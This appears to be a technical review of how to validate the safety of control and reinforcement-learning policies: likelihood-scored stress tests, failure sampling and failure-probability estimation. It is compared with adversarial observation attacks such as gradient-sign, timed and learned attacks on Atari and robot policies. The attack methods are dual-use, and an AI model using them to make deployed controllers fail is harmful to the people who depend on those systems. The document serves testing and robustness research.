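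Some conflicts involved only aircraft that the tested policy controlled. With two uncooperative aircraft, 0.34 aircraft per episode had such conflicts, compared with 0.21 under random speed changes. The searcher could therefore cause failures indirectly, by making the tested policy bring one aircraft too close to another.

A second search varied the speed limits instead, with the tested policy controlling all 30 aircraft. The worst combination of minimum and maximum speed it found put 5.4 aircraft per episode in conflict, compared with 2.6 for random combinations. No pilot misbehaved in these tests, so the conflicts seem due more directly to the policy. But the policy can only adjust speed, and a narrow speed range may prevent any controller with that limitation from keeping the aircraft apart.

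### Taxiing between the painted lines

The taxiing network of Julian and colleagues receives an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image and steers the aircraft towards the centreline. In 400 random test runs without added disturbance, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre off the centreline after 20 seconds. At every step of the stress test, the search chose a direction in which to shift the steering and a limit on the change to any pixel. A verification tool then designed a disturbed image to shift the steering as far as possible in that direction within that limit.

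With a high limit, pushing the steering steadily to one side was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. With a slightly lower limit, a steady push was too weak, so the search turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, which sent it across the centreline and off the other side. With six error levels to choose from, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth, further each time.

Julian and colleagues replayed the search's steering strategy from different points along the taxiway. The swing took the aircraft to the edge only when it crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. The disturbances also darkened the lines at the edges of the taxiway, which suggests that the network relies on those lines to estimate the aircraft's position.

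This finding is useful because an engineer can see from it which images the network handles badly. The likelihoods are less reliable, because the score depends only on the largest change to any pixel. A pattern designed to mislead the network therefore scores the same as random speckle of the same size. Yet when Julian and colleagues used the worst of 5,000 random patterns at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres, half the distance that counted as failure. Failures found with designed patterns are thus probably much rarer than their scores suggest.

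### Which patterns recur?

Three patterns appear in more than one study: errors that persist over several steps, policies that are weaker on one side, and sensitivity to one input. The stress-testing method can also produce each of these patterns.

The best evidence that persistent errors matter comes from tests without a search, because their results can't be artifacts of a search method or its score. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) disturbed four reinforcement learning agents on the cart-pole task. A sudden, sustained change hurt their performance much more than white noise, which varies independently from step to step, and even small sustained changes caused a large drop in reward. This agrees with Pei and colleagues' results, in which constant offsets made a robot hand fail.

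Searches are weaker evidence on this point because some favour persistent disturbances. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained a searcher that can change its disturbance only gradually, so it has to produce persistent ones. Their study does show that such disturbances can defeat a policy trained on random ones within the same limits. The policy landed less precisely even though its observations included the disturbances.

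The minimum-noise score also favours spreading errors over many steps. In the toy vehicle example, where the vehicle corrects 10% of its observed offset at each step, minimizing the largest error gives a constant error of 1.54 standard deviations, which scores nearly as well on likelihood as the most likely failure.

Now suppose the vehicle corrects 90% at each step. Minimizing the largest error gives ten equal errors of 1 standard deviation. The most likely failure is almost entirely one error of 1.1 standard deviations at the last step, and it is about 80 times as likely as the ten equal errors. Judged by the minimum-noise score, the vehicle would appear vulnerable to persistent errors, even though its most likely failure comes from a brief one. For Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a first check would be to rescore the published noise sequences with a realistic noise model. A full answer would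 require a new search, because the minimum-noise search may have missed the most likely failures.

A policy can appear to fail in only one direction because the search missed failures in the other. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) tests a hand-written pendulum controller that can fail to the left or the right. With continuous disturbances, a search using a single Gaussian policy tended to find failures on only one side. It underestimated the failure rate by 51% on average, about what one would expect from missing one of two equally likely sides. When the search used two such policies, each specialized in one side, and the average underestimate fell to 4%.

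Repeated runs of the same searcher don't solve this problem. Lipkis and Agogino point out that, with enough training, the top results of adaptive stress testing all become minor variations of one optimum. A hundred failures to the right may therefore amount to one finding and not show whether the policy also fails to the left.

This artefact does not explain the Cart Pole and pendulum results. The minimum-noise search considers every action on both sides, and Delecki and colleagues found many pendulum failures in both directions. The lopsidedness is probably real in both policies, but each result comes from a single trained network. If the lopsidedness arose by chance during training, another network trained on the same task could be lopsided the other way.

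In a symmetric task, a tester can look for unequal treatment of the two sides by running one more episode. After a failure to the right, for example, the tester mirrors the starting state and all the observation errors, then runs the episode again. If the policy survives the mirrored episode, it does not treat the two sides equally.

The ACAS Xu network is sensitive to errors in one input, the bearing, and the lunar lander to errors in its height. A conventional autopilot can have the same weakness. In their later study of failure probability, Delecki and colleagues tested an F-16 system that prevents ground collisions by levelling the wings and then pulling up. Their method increased the error in the observed roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. A simpler search method, which ignores the aircraft's state when it chooses the errors, produced only a small average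 error, so its results alone would not have revealed the importance of the roll angle at that moment.

The noise model can also make one input more prominent in the failures found. In the lander study, the standard deviation of the height error was 1, compared with about 0.3 for horizontal speed and 0.14 for rotation rate. The units differ, so these numbers can't be used to tell which sensor is worst, but a less accurate height sensor makes large height errors more likely under the noise model, so the search penalizes them less. With a more accurate height sensor, the most likely failure might involve a different measurement.

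Two studies of a similar crosswalk, both with rule-based drivers, suggest how much the choice of score can change the failures found. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used a score that discourages small persistent errors, and the best collisions their learned searcher found had almost no sensor noise most of the time. Delecki and colleagues used a Gaussian likelihood in their 2023 study. In their likelier collisions, the pedestrian walked almost normally, but sensor noise made the car misjudge the pedestrian's distance or speed. Starting positions and noise levels may also explain part of the difference, so isolating the effect of the score would require testing both scores in the same setup.

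## What does one likely failure say about other failures and overall risk?

A search for the most likely failure returns one noise sequence. The sequence shows that the system can fail and gives engineers a concrete case to study, but it doesn't show how else the system fails or how often. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. They argue that estimating the probability also achieves the other two, because it produces a distribution of failures from which a tester can easily pick the most likely.

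The total failure probability, P, is the chance that an episode with random noise ends in failure. It differs from the most likely failure, which is a single sequence, and from the failure distribution, which describes how common each kind of failure is among all failures.

If p is the noise model's density and P is the total probability of failure, the failure distribution gives each failing sequence the density p(sequence) / P and each safe sequence zero. P is the same for all sequences, so the most likely failure is the highest peak of the failure distribution. The height of that peak does not determine its width or whether the distribution has other peaks.

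### A failure rate of 3.3 in a million

The toy vehicle, which fails if it ends ten steps at least 1 unit from the centre, is simple enough for an exact answer. Its final position is a weighted sum of ten independent Gaussian errors, so the position is Gaussian too. The squared weights add up to 4.623, which gives:

standard deviation of x(10) = 0.1 × √4.623 = 0.215

distance to the failure line = 1 / 0.215 = 4.65 standard deviations

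A Gaussian variable has a 1.65 in a million chance of falling at least that far above its mean, and the same chance of falling at least that far below it. The total failure probability is therefore about 3.3 in a million, or one failure in 300,000 episodes.

The density of the most likely sequence does not give this figure, because density depends on the units. It is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ in the original units, but about 20 if one unit is 10 cm and the errors are measured in metres. Dropping the constant part of the log density leaves e^−10.8, or 20 in a million, which is still six times too high.

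For this vehicle, the most likely failure is enough to estimate the probability of failure. The loop is linear and the noise is Gaussian, so a flat boundary on each side separates the failing noise sequences from the safe ones. The most likely failure has a log-likelihood 10.8 nats below that of the most likely noise sequence. This puts the boundary √(2 × 10.8) = 4.65 standard deviations away, and that distance determines the probability. Structural engineers call this approximation the "first-order reliability method".

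With a neural network policy, the boundary can have any shape. The table compares the toy vehicle with two invented systems that also receive ten unit Gaussian errors. In all three, the most likely failure has a log-likelihood penalty of 10.8 nats.

| The system fails if | Total failure probability |
|---|---|
| Each error is between 0 and 0.2 above its value in the toy vehicle's likeliest sequence | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
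| The final position is at least 1 unit from the centre (the toy vehicle) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The squared errors add up to at least 21.6, in any pattern | 1.7 × 10⁻² |

The last row is the worst case, because no noise sequence with a smaller sum of squares than the true most likely failure can cause a failure. That sum therefore gives an upper limit on the risk, but the limit becomes useless in long episodes. With 1,200 error values, the squared errors in an ordinary noise sequence add up to about 1,200, so ruling out sums below 21.6 excludes almost no sequences.

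### Typical failures and mode collapse

The most likely failure of the toy vehicle is a smooth ramp of errors that all point the same way, but hardly any real failure would look like this. If a tester ran random episodes until thousands had failed, the errors in those failures would scatter around the ramp almost as much as ordinary noise does. The failures would have an average negative log-likelihood of 16.3 nats, which makes a typical one about 240 times less likely than the ramp. Irregular failures are still far more common overall because there are so many more ways for them to happen. More than half of the failures would contain at least one error that pushed the vehicle back towards safety.

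A greater danger is mode collapse, in which the search misses a whole group of failures. Suppose the toy vehicle has 1 unit of room on the left and 1.05 units on the right. The most likely failure on the right then has a log-likelihood penalty of 11.9 nats, compared with 10.8 on the left. About 24% of all failures would still happen on the right. But a searcher trained to maximize its score would learn to fail only on the left, because every episode that fails on the right lowers its average.

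Mode collapse in adaptive stress testing is mainly a consequence of its goal, and a better optimizer makes it worse. Lipkis and Agogino explain that any variety in the results comes from incomplete exploration and from how many inferior solutions the algorithm stores. Testers often restart the search from many initial states to try to reach another mode. Lipkis and Agogino describe this as a Monte Carlo search over starting states, and point out that tree search wastes much of the work because it shares nothing between starts.

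### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

One alternative is to draw samples from the failure distribution instead of looking for its peak. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in many small steps. Here the samples are noise sequences, and the network also takes as input a target "robustness", which is how close the episode should come to failure.

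Their method, DiFS, works like this:

1. Draw noise sequences from the noise model, run them in the simulator, and measure the robustness of each episode.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the episodes, usually half, come at least that close to failure. Train the diffusion model on these results.
3. Ask the model for new sequences, with target values spread evenly between the current threshold and failure.
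4. Run the new sequences and measure how close they really came.
5. Tighten the threshold using the new results, add them to the data, and retrain the model on the episodes that came closest to failure.
6. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure, then ask the model for failures only.

DiFS needs only black-box access. Its gradual threshold lets it train on near misses before it has sampled any failures. But it does not apply correction weights to its samples, so if an early version of the model misses some failures, later versions may never recover them. DiFS produces examples of failures but does not estimate P.

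To check the samples, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 true failures of each system by random testing. For the lunar lander, this took two billion episodes and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They compared the true failures with 1,000 samples from each trained method, using two measures. For both measures, they first drew a neighbourhood around each true failure, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest true failure.

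- Density counts how many of these neighbourhoods an average generated failure falls into, divided by five. It is low if the generated failures are unlike the true ones, and it can exceed 1 if they cluster where true failures are common.
- Coverage is the share of true failures that have at least one generated failure in their neighbourhood. It is low if the method misses part of the failure distribution.

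| System and method | Share of runs that failed | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, AST | 91% | 0.113 | 3.1% |
| Lunar lander, DiFS | 67% | 0.653 | 87.6% |
| F-16, AST | 41% | 0.156 | 0.2% |
| F-16, DiFS | 69% | 0.886 | 98.1% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing (AST) was the better method for causing failures, and 91% of its runs failed. But its samples covered about 31 of the 1,000 true failures, so it was by far the worse method for learning what failures look like. An engineer who saw only the failure rate would probably consider the search a success.

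AST's results on the F-16 also varied widely between training runs. The average of 41% has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points over five runs, about what one would expect if two runs nearly always caused a crash and three almost never did.

AST can have low coverage without missing a failure mode. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate groups among the noise sequences and found none for the F-16, yet AST covered only 0.2% of the F-16's failures. More likely, AST stayed close to one peak, while typical failures lie some way from it, as they do with the toy vehicle. AST was also not designed for the task used in the comparison. The results are good evidence against treating AST's output as a sample of failures, but weaker evidence that AST is bad at finding the most likely failure.

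The lander did have two modes. Its controller was a hand-written heuristic, not a trained policy, and touching down outside the landing pad counted as failure. The noise affected the observed horizontal position and orientation, with a new error at each of 200 steps. The main failure pattern was a constant offset in both observations, in one direction or the other, which made the lander drift sideways, much as the toy vehicle does. In Delecki and colleagues' 2023 study, the lander failed by landing too hard, and its most likely failure needed a height error that changed sign. The pattern therefore depends on the definition of failure as well as on the task.

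It is unclear whether DiFS would cover the failures of a trained neural network equally well, because such a network could have more and narrower failure modes.

Diffusion models can miss failure modes too. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, an imbalance in the data caused the model to miss collisions with vehicles coming from some of the roads at an intersection. Warner and colleagues used both AST and DiFS on their truck planner and note that the choice of solver may affect which failure modes a tester finds.

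### From a found failure to a probability

Importance sampling can turn a found failure into an estimate of P. The tester deliberately draws noise from a distribution q under which failures are common, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for how much more often q produces it. The method rests on rewriting one integral. If fail(n) is 1 when the noise sequence n causes a failure and 0 otherwise:

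P = ∫ fail(n) p(n) dn = ∫ fail(n) × [p(n) / q(n)] × q(n) dn

The right-hand side is an average over sequences drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it by running N such sequences, adding up the weights p(n)/q(n) of those that fail, and dividing by N. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Its precision depends on q. The ideal choice is the failure distribution itself, because every sample would then be a failure with the same weight, P, and one episode would give the exact answer. Building this distribution requires already knowing P, but adaptive stress testing finds the distribution's peak. Lipkis and Agogino therefore shift the noise model to centre it on the found failure, which means the tester adds fresh random noise to the found sequence at every step.

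They also leave out the shift at random in a small share ε of the steps, which caps each step's weight at 1/ε. They set ε to 0.05, so the cap is 20. Over ten steps, the weights could still multiply to about 10¹³, so the cap only loosely limits the total weight in long episodes.

For the toy vehicle, the shift alone is enough to estimate the probability of failing on one side, 1.65 in a million, to within about 7% using a thousand episodes. Random testing would need more than 100 million episodes for the same precision. When sampling is centred on the most likely failure, about half of the episodes fail, and each failure has a weight of at most 20 millionths in the estimate.

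But the true probability is twice as high, because the vehicle can also fail on the other side. The estimate includes those failures only in theory. Shifted Gaussian noise can produce any sequence, but the chance that a shifted episode fails on the other side is about 7 × 10⁻²¹, so no practical test would contain one. The tester would report half the true risk with an apparent error of 7%.

Adding a failure from the other side to q fixes this, but only if the tester combines the two correctly. Lipkis and Agogino advise randomly choosing one of the discovered failures at the start of each episode and using it until the end. If the choice changed at every step, positive and negative shifts would largely cancel out, and neither failure would occur.

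A poor starting failure is even more harmful than a missing one. Suppose the search stopped early and returned the toy vehicle's crude failure, a single error of ten standard deviations at the last step. Noise centred on this sequence also makes about half of the episodes fail, so the test appears to work. But nearly all of these failures have tiny weights, because they contain an error that almost never occurs. The failures that make up most of the true probability have a last error near 2, which q hardly ever produces. After a thousand episodes, the estimate would typically be below one in a trillion, more than a million times too low. The measured spread would also be tiny, so the tester would see no sign of the problem in the results.

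Lipkis and Agogino also report that partly trained searchers consistently gave estimates that were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in safety testing.

### A landing with a known answer

Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on a problem whose failure probability can be calculated exactly. A small aircraft approaches a runway slightly off the centreline, and a random gust moves it sideways at each of ten steps. The aircraft fails if it arrives more than 1 unit from the centreline. The standard deviation is 0.1 for the starting offset and 0.03 for each gust, which gives a failure probability of 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. Random testing would take about 2.5 trillion episodes, on average, to produce one failure.

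Lipkis and Agogino trained a searcher with soft actor-critic for 25,000 episodes. It learned a policy instead of a single sequence of gusts, so it could respond to any starting position, and it learned to push the aircraft off either side of the runway. From each starting position, however, such a policy represents only the more likely of the two failures. They then ran ten million episodes with gusts centred on the searcher's choices. The estimated failure probability was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which was 19% too low.

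The estimate is impressive for such a rare event, since random testing would have needed over a million times as many episodes for similar precision. But its standard deviation is 1.38 × 10⁻¹³, and the interval within three standard deviations runs from below zero to 7.39 × 10⁻¹³, so it gives no useful lower limit.

The starting positions probably account for much of this uncertainty. The method shifts the gusts but draws the starting offsets from their normal distribution. With the published parameters, a typical failure starts about 0.53 units off the centreline, which is more than five standard deviations. Ten million random starts contain only one or two that extreme, so much of the estimate depends on a few episodes. A tester could fix this by also shifting the starting positions and correcting the weights.

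The example also provides little evidence about controllers, because the gusts disturbed the aircraft's motion, not its observations, and the aircraft did nothing to correct its path. The study has only one of the three features, likelihood scoring. Lipkis and Agogino warn that the estimates get worse over longer episodes, because a shifted noise model matches the failure distribution less closely. They suggest also running an ordinary Monte Carlo test to get an independent upper limit on the risk.

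### Estimating the logarithm of the risk

*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) replaced importance sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method starts from a sequence known to fail and repeatedly makes a small random change to it. If the changed sequence no longer fails, the algorithm keeps the old one, and if it still fails and is more likely, the algorithm accepts it. A changed sequence that still fails but is less likely is accepted only some of the time, for example half of the time if it is half as likely. In the long run, the sequences follow the failure distribution.

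These chains usually waste many steps before reaching the likely failures, and they cannot start without a failure. Adaptive stress testing solves both problems by supplying a likely failure as the starting point.

Lipkis and Agogino also use path sampling to find P, because the samples alone do not give it. They build a series of distributions that begins with the noise model and penalizes distance from failure more and more heavily, until only failures remain. At many points along this path, they measure how fast the logarithm of the total probability is falling. Adding up these rates gives the logarithm of P.

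In their test, a drone had to stay above a minimum altitude for five steps while random disturbances moved it up or down. The true failure probability was 9.85 × 10⁻¹², which has a natural logarithm of −25.34. After about ten million episodes, their estimate of the logarithm was −25.48, with a standard deviation of 0.58. This gives a probability of 8.6 × 10⁻¹², uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. This interval cannot include zero, unlike the one in the landing example.

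Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of the logarithm were too high by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, which is at least the safer direction for an error. Lipkis and Agogino have measured this bias but not explained it mathematically.

The drone's control system was assumed to have failed, so this test had no active controller either. A second example had a handwritten controller with a deliberate programming error. The drone was supposed to hover over a point, but the error stopped it from correcting its position along two diagonal corridors. The searcher found the corridors after about 10,000 episodes, while ten million random episodes produced no failure. Lipkis and Agogino do not report a failure probability for this case. Estimating one would be a harder test, because a chain that makes small changes to one failure may take very long to reach failures in the other corridor.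 Both examples disturb motion instead of observations, so they share only the likelihood scoring with the method this report covers.

### Letting the shift depend on the state

A fixed shift suits only one failure. In their December 2024 study of failure probability, Delecki and colleagues instead train a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a mean and spread for the next error, so the errors can push a pendulum whichever way it is already leaning. The weight of an episode is the product, over all steps, of the error's density under the noise model divided by its density under the network.

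This resembles an AST searcher, but Delecki and colleagues train the network to match the failure distribution. Their measure of mismatch heavily penalizes the network for giving low probability to failures that occur. A searcher that maximizes likelihood has no such penalty for ignoring a mode.

They compared the method with random testing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple noise distribution to its most successful samples. Each method had ten trials per system, with 50,000 episodes per trial. The table shows the average error in the estimated failure probability, where −50% means the estimate was half the true value.

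| System | Noise in observations? | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | −39% | −54% | −4% |
| Pedestrian crossing | Yes, and in the pedestrian's motion | +15% | −22% | −2% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | No | +30% | −18% | −5% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Yes | +39% | +63% | +6% |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method found only falls to one side, and its estimates were about half the true value. The spread across the ten trials was only 5 percentage points, so comparing the trials did not reveal that falls to the other side were missing.

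Random testing is unbiased, but 50,000 episodes contain only about one pendulum failure on average, so individual estimates varied widely.

The errors of the state-dependent method are too small to measure precisely here. Delecki and colleagues estimated the "true" values from ten million random episodes, which would contain only about 200 pendulum failures, so the pendulum reference value is uncertain by about 7%. The failure probabilities, between 2 and 7 in 100,000, are far higher than those in Lipkis and Agogino's examples. The crossing and F-16 tests lack one of the three features because their controllers follow hand-written rules.

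The best evidence that importance sampling works on policies trained by deep reinforcement learning comes from Uesato and colleagues, who varied starting conditions instead of observation noise. They trained a network to predict which conditions would make the policy fail, ran more episodes from those conditions, and weighted the results to correct for the extra sampling. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide training data for the network, so they used records from earlier in the policy's training, when it was weaker. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for a driving policy.

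The approach assumes that the finished policy fails in roughly the same conditions as its weaker versions. A weakness that appeared only late in training would be hard for the predictor to learn. The approach would also be difficult to extend to observation noise, because the predictor would have to judge whole noise sequences instead of one starting condition.

### Certificates from random noise

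Some testers bound the failure rate by running random episodes instead of searching for failures. *CORE-RL* (October 2026) does this for policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, which it treats as black boxes supplied by an outside vendor. An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete its task or exceeds a safety limit.

*CORE-RL* uses the number of failures to calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true failure rate that is valid for any number of episodes. It accepts a policy at a given noise setting if this limit is at most 5%, with 90% confidence across all settings. If only one setting is tested, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to accept the policy. The tester needs 306 episodes if there are 10 failures, and 2,275 if there are 100.

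Such a test can expose a fragile policy. One policy that controls a simulated four-legged robot failed in 0.8% of episodes without noise and in 92% with Gaussian observation noise at a level of 0.05, scaled to the range of each input. The policy never exceeded its safety limit in the noisy episodes, so a tester who counted only safety violations would have recorded no failures.

Near the cutoff, acceptance depends partly on chance. A policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes without noise and was rejected. With noise added to its actions, it failed in 4.4% and was accepted, although the noise almost certainly did not make it safer.

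*CORE-RL* also calculates lower limits on the average reward, but some are nearly useless. In one navigation task, a policy had an average reward of 21.7 and a lower limit of −278. The formula uses only the widest possible range of an episode's reward, and the 300-point margin corresponds to an assumed range of 20,000.

The limits on the failure rate are much more informative, and unlike an importance sampling estimate, they don't depend on a search finding every failure mode. A failure mode that accounts for 20% of episodes will show up even if nobody looked for it. But the guarantee applies only to the tested policy, simulator, starting conditions and noise model. *CORE-RL* trained one network per algorithm and task, so its results may not hold for another network trained in the same way.

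Testing 10,000 episodes without a failure shows, with 90% confidence, only that the failure rate for a single noise setting is below about 1 in 4,300, so it cannot measure rarer failures. The toy vehicle, whose true failure rate is 3.3 in a million, would have a 97% chance of passing such a test without a failure. The tester would then learn neither that rate nor that the vehicle fails because of a run of small errors in one direction. If its sensor had a constant bias instead of independent noise, the vehicle would fail in 12% of episodes, more than 500 times the certified limit.

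*CORE-RL* also includes a bounded "adversarial" perturbation, but the results do not show what a capable attacker could do. With the perturbation limited to 0.06 on each observation, the four-legged robot's failure rate rose only to 3.1%, compared with 92% for random noise at 0.05. Either the two kinds of noise use different scales or the attack is weak. In both cases, passing this test is little evidence that the policy would withstand errors chosen to do the most harm.

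## How does this differ from an adversarial observation attack?

An adversarial observation attack adds errors to what a policy observes to reduce its reward as much as possible within a limit on the errors' size, regardless of how unlikely the errors are. Like likelihood-weighted stress testing, most published attacks perturb observations and target policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, but they do not score errors by likelihood.

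### From single images to learned attackers

The first attacks treated each observation as a separate image. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies to play four Atari games and then perturbed the images that the policies received. They used the fast gradient sign method, which needs the network's weights. The method calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the policy's preference for its favourite action. It then changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that weakens this preference:

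error = ε × sign(gradient)

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by at least half. A change that small disappears when a program stores the image with the usual 256 brightness levels. An ordinary camera could not transmit it, so an attacker would probably have to alter the numbers inside the software.

Such small errors can do so much damage because there are so many of them. The policies received four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy's output is a sum of these numbers with weights of equal size. If the errors are equal in size and have random signs, most of them cancel out, and their combined effect is typically about 168 times that of a single error (168 is the square root of 28,224). If an attacker chooses the signs so that all the errors push the output the same way, their combined effect is 28,224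 times that of a single error. This is 168 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size, and random noise would practically never produce such a pattern.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) also compares designed errors with random noise, on the game of Pong.

Perturbing every frame is often unnecessary, and it makes an attack easier to detect. In Pong, an error hardly matters unless the ball is close to the paddle. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong et al., 2017) therefore limits the number of attacked steps. Its "strategically timed" attack measures the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters, so the attack perturbs the image only when the gap exceeds a threshold, and pushes the policy towards the action it was least likely to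 take. In five Atari games, this reduced the reward as much as attacking every frame, but attacked only a quarter as many steps.

Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting" attack, which tries to lead the policy to a state the attacker has picked. A video-prediction network forecasts where different action sequences would lead, and a planner picks the sequence that ends closest to the target. The attacker perturbs the image so that the policy takes the first planned action, then plans again from the next frame. More than 70% of these attacks reached their target. A stress test has a similar goal, since it also steers the system into a chosen set of states, but unlike the enchanting attack, it favors likely errors.

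Both attacks use rules of thumb to pick the errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the best possible attack. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds to the ordinary decision process a set B(s) of the false observations that the attacker may show when the true state is s. Typically, B(s) contains every observation within a fixed distance of s. The policy acts on the false observation, and the simulator moves on from the true state, as in the noisy closed loop of a stress test.

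For a fixed policy, the reward under the best attack satisfies:

value(s) = the minimum, over all observations in B(s), of the average of [reward + γ × value(next state)]

Here γ is the discount factor. The equation accounts for later steps, so the best attack may include a step that is harmless now but leads to disaster later. The fast gradient sign method accounts for only the current step.

Zhang and colleagues present the attacker as a model of both worst-case measurement noise and a malicious person. They also show that defending against the best attack can be harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best in every state and needs no memory, but such a policy may not exist when there is an attacker.

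A year later, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned the theory into a practical attack by training a second neural network to choose the errors. Whenever the policy earns a reward of r, this attacking network earns −r. They clipped each error to the permitted size before adding it to the observation. Training the attacking network requires running the policy but doesn't require its gradients.

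The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes for four simulated robots. The random noise was uniform and had the same maximum size as the learned attack's errors.

| Task | Numbers observed | No noise | Random noise | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

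The learned attack made the robot run backwards on Ant and HalfCheetah, so the reward was negative. Random noise reduced the Ant policy's reward by only 7%. Ant has the most inputs of the four tasks, which fits the argument about cancelling errors, although four tasks with different size limits are weak evidence for it.

The averages also don't show some of the effect of random noise. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of the reward rose from 98 to 1,378, so some noisy episodes must have scored far below the average. An attack doesn't show which random errors caused those bad episodes, while a likelihood-scored search is designed to find those errors.

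Some of these weaknesses do not come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a policy that was stored as a table and was optimal for a small grid world without noise. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one cell and make it walk into a trap repeatedly.

### What newer attacks have changed

Attacks can work without access to the policy's weights, which makes them less different from stress tests than they first appear. Huang and colleagues showed earlier that errors designed for one policy often work on another policy trained for the same game. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) estimated gradients by changing one input at a time and observing the policy's output. This takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for a stack of Atari frames, so they developed a method that samples only the inputs that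 seem to matter. They also attacked a real robot with a printed patch.

*SEBA* (2025) attacks policies that act on camera images without using their gradients, and reports larger drops in reward than earlier attacks that use them. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an attacker with even less access, who can add errors to the observations but cannot read them. Other researchers still assume full access because they want to study the worst case. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), the attacker knows all the weights of a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. One attack alters an observation so that the model represents it as a different state, and the planner then starts from the wrong state.

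An attack can also have a goal closer to failure than to low reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several attacks on policies that have to respect a safety limit, including one that maximizes the predicted safety cost instead of minimizing reward. The paper also tests uniform random noise to check whether undirected errors are enough to cause violations.

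*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) addresses the problem that a best policy may not exist. It lets policies use everything they have observed so far and gives the first algorithm for finding an approximate equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the attacker can gain much by changing strategy.

A weak attack can make a policy look robust. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (Abdeen and Jin, 2025) used gradient attacks on three walking and running policies. Hopper's reward fell to almost zero once the errors reached 0.5, while HalfCheetah kept about 1,500 of its 2,500 points even with errors of 2.0. Yet the learned attack had made another HalfCheetah policy run backwards with errors of only 0.15. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the policies differ and the two studies may scale their inputs differently. But Abdeen and Jin also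 found that a single gradient step did more damage than attacks that refine the error over several steps. Multi-step attacks are normally stronger, so better attacks on these policies probably exist. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a shared library of attacks and defences, should make such comparisons easier.

### The same decision process with a different reward

A learned attack and an adaptive stress test have almost the same structure. In both, a fixed policy is part of the environment, and a second learning agent chooses an error at every step. They differ in their rewards and their limits on the errors.

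| | Adversarial observation attack | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lowest total reward | Likeliest noise sequence that ends in failure |
| Limit on the errors | Usually a hard bound at each step | A cost for every error, added up over the episode |
| Access | Often the policy's gradients, sometimes only queries or simulation | Simulation only |
| Question | What could an opponent do? | What might happen by chance? |

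A programmer could turn the learned attack into a stress test without changing the training algorithm. They would remove the clipping, so that errors can have any size, and replace the reward of −r with log p(noise(t)) at each step, plus the usual penalty if the episode ends safely.

Lowering a policy's reward can be a different goal from causing an accident, even when the errors are small. A policy can lose most of its reward without an accident, for example by standing still, and it can collect a high reward for most of an episode before it crashes. If the task's reward doesn't penalize crashes heavily, the attack that lowers reward the most may not cause one.

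The limits are related because each amounts to a noise model. A hard bound corresponds to uniform noise, in which all errors up to the bound are equally likely and larger ones are impossible. A stress test with this noise model would give every permitted failure of the same length the same score, so it would search for any failure within the bound.

Lin and colleagues limit the number of attacked steps, which resembles assuming that a sensor is only occasionally faulty. If each reading independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, each faulty reading lowers the log-likelihood by about 4.6 nats relative to a normal one. A failure that needs two faulty readings is then more likely than one that needs eight, provided that all errors within a faulty reading are equally likely.

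For Gaussian noise, the match can be exact. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker one budget, B, for the whole episode:

√(sum of all squared errors) ≤ B

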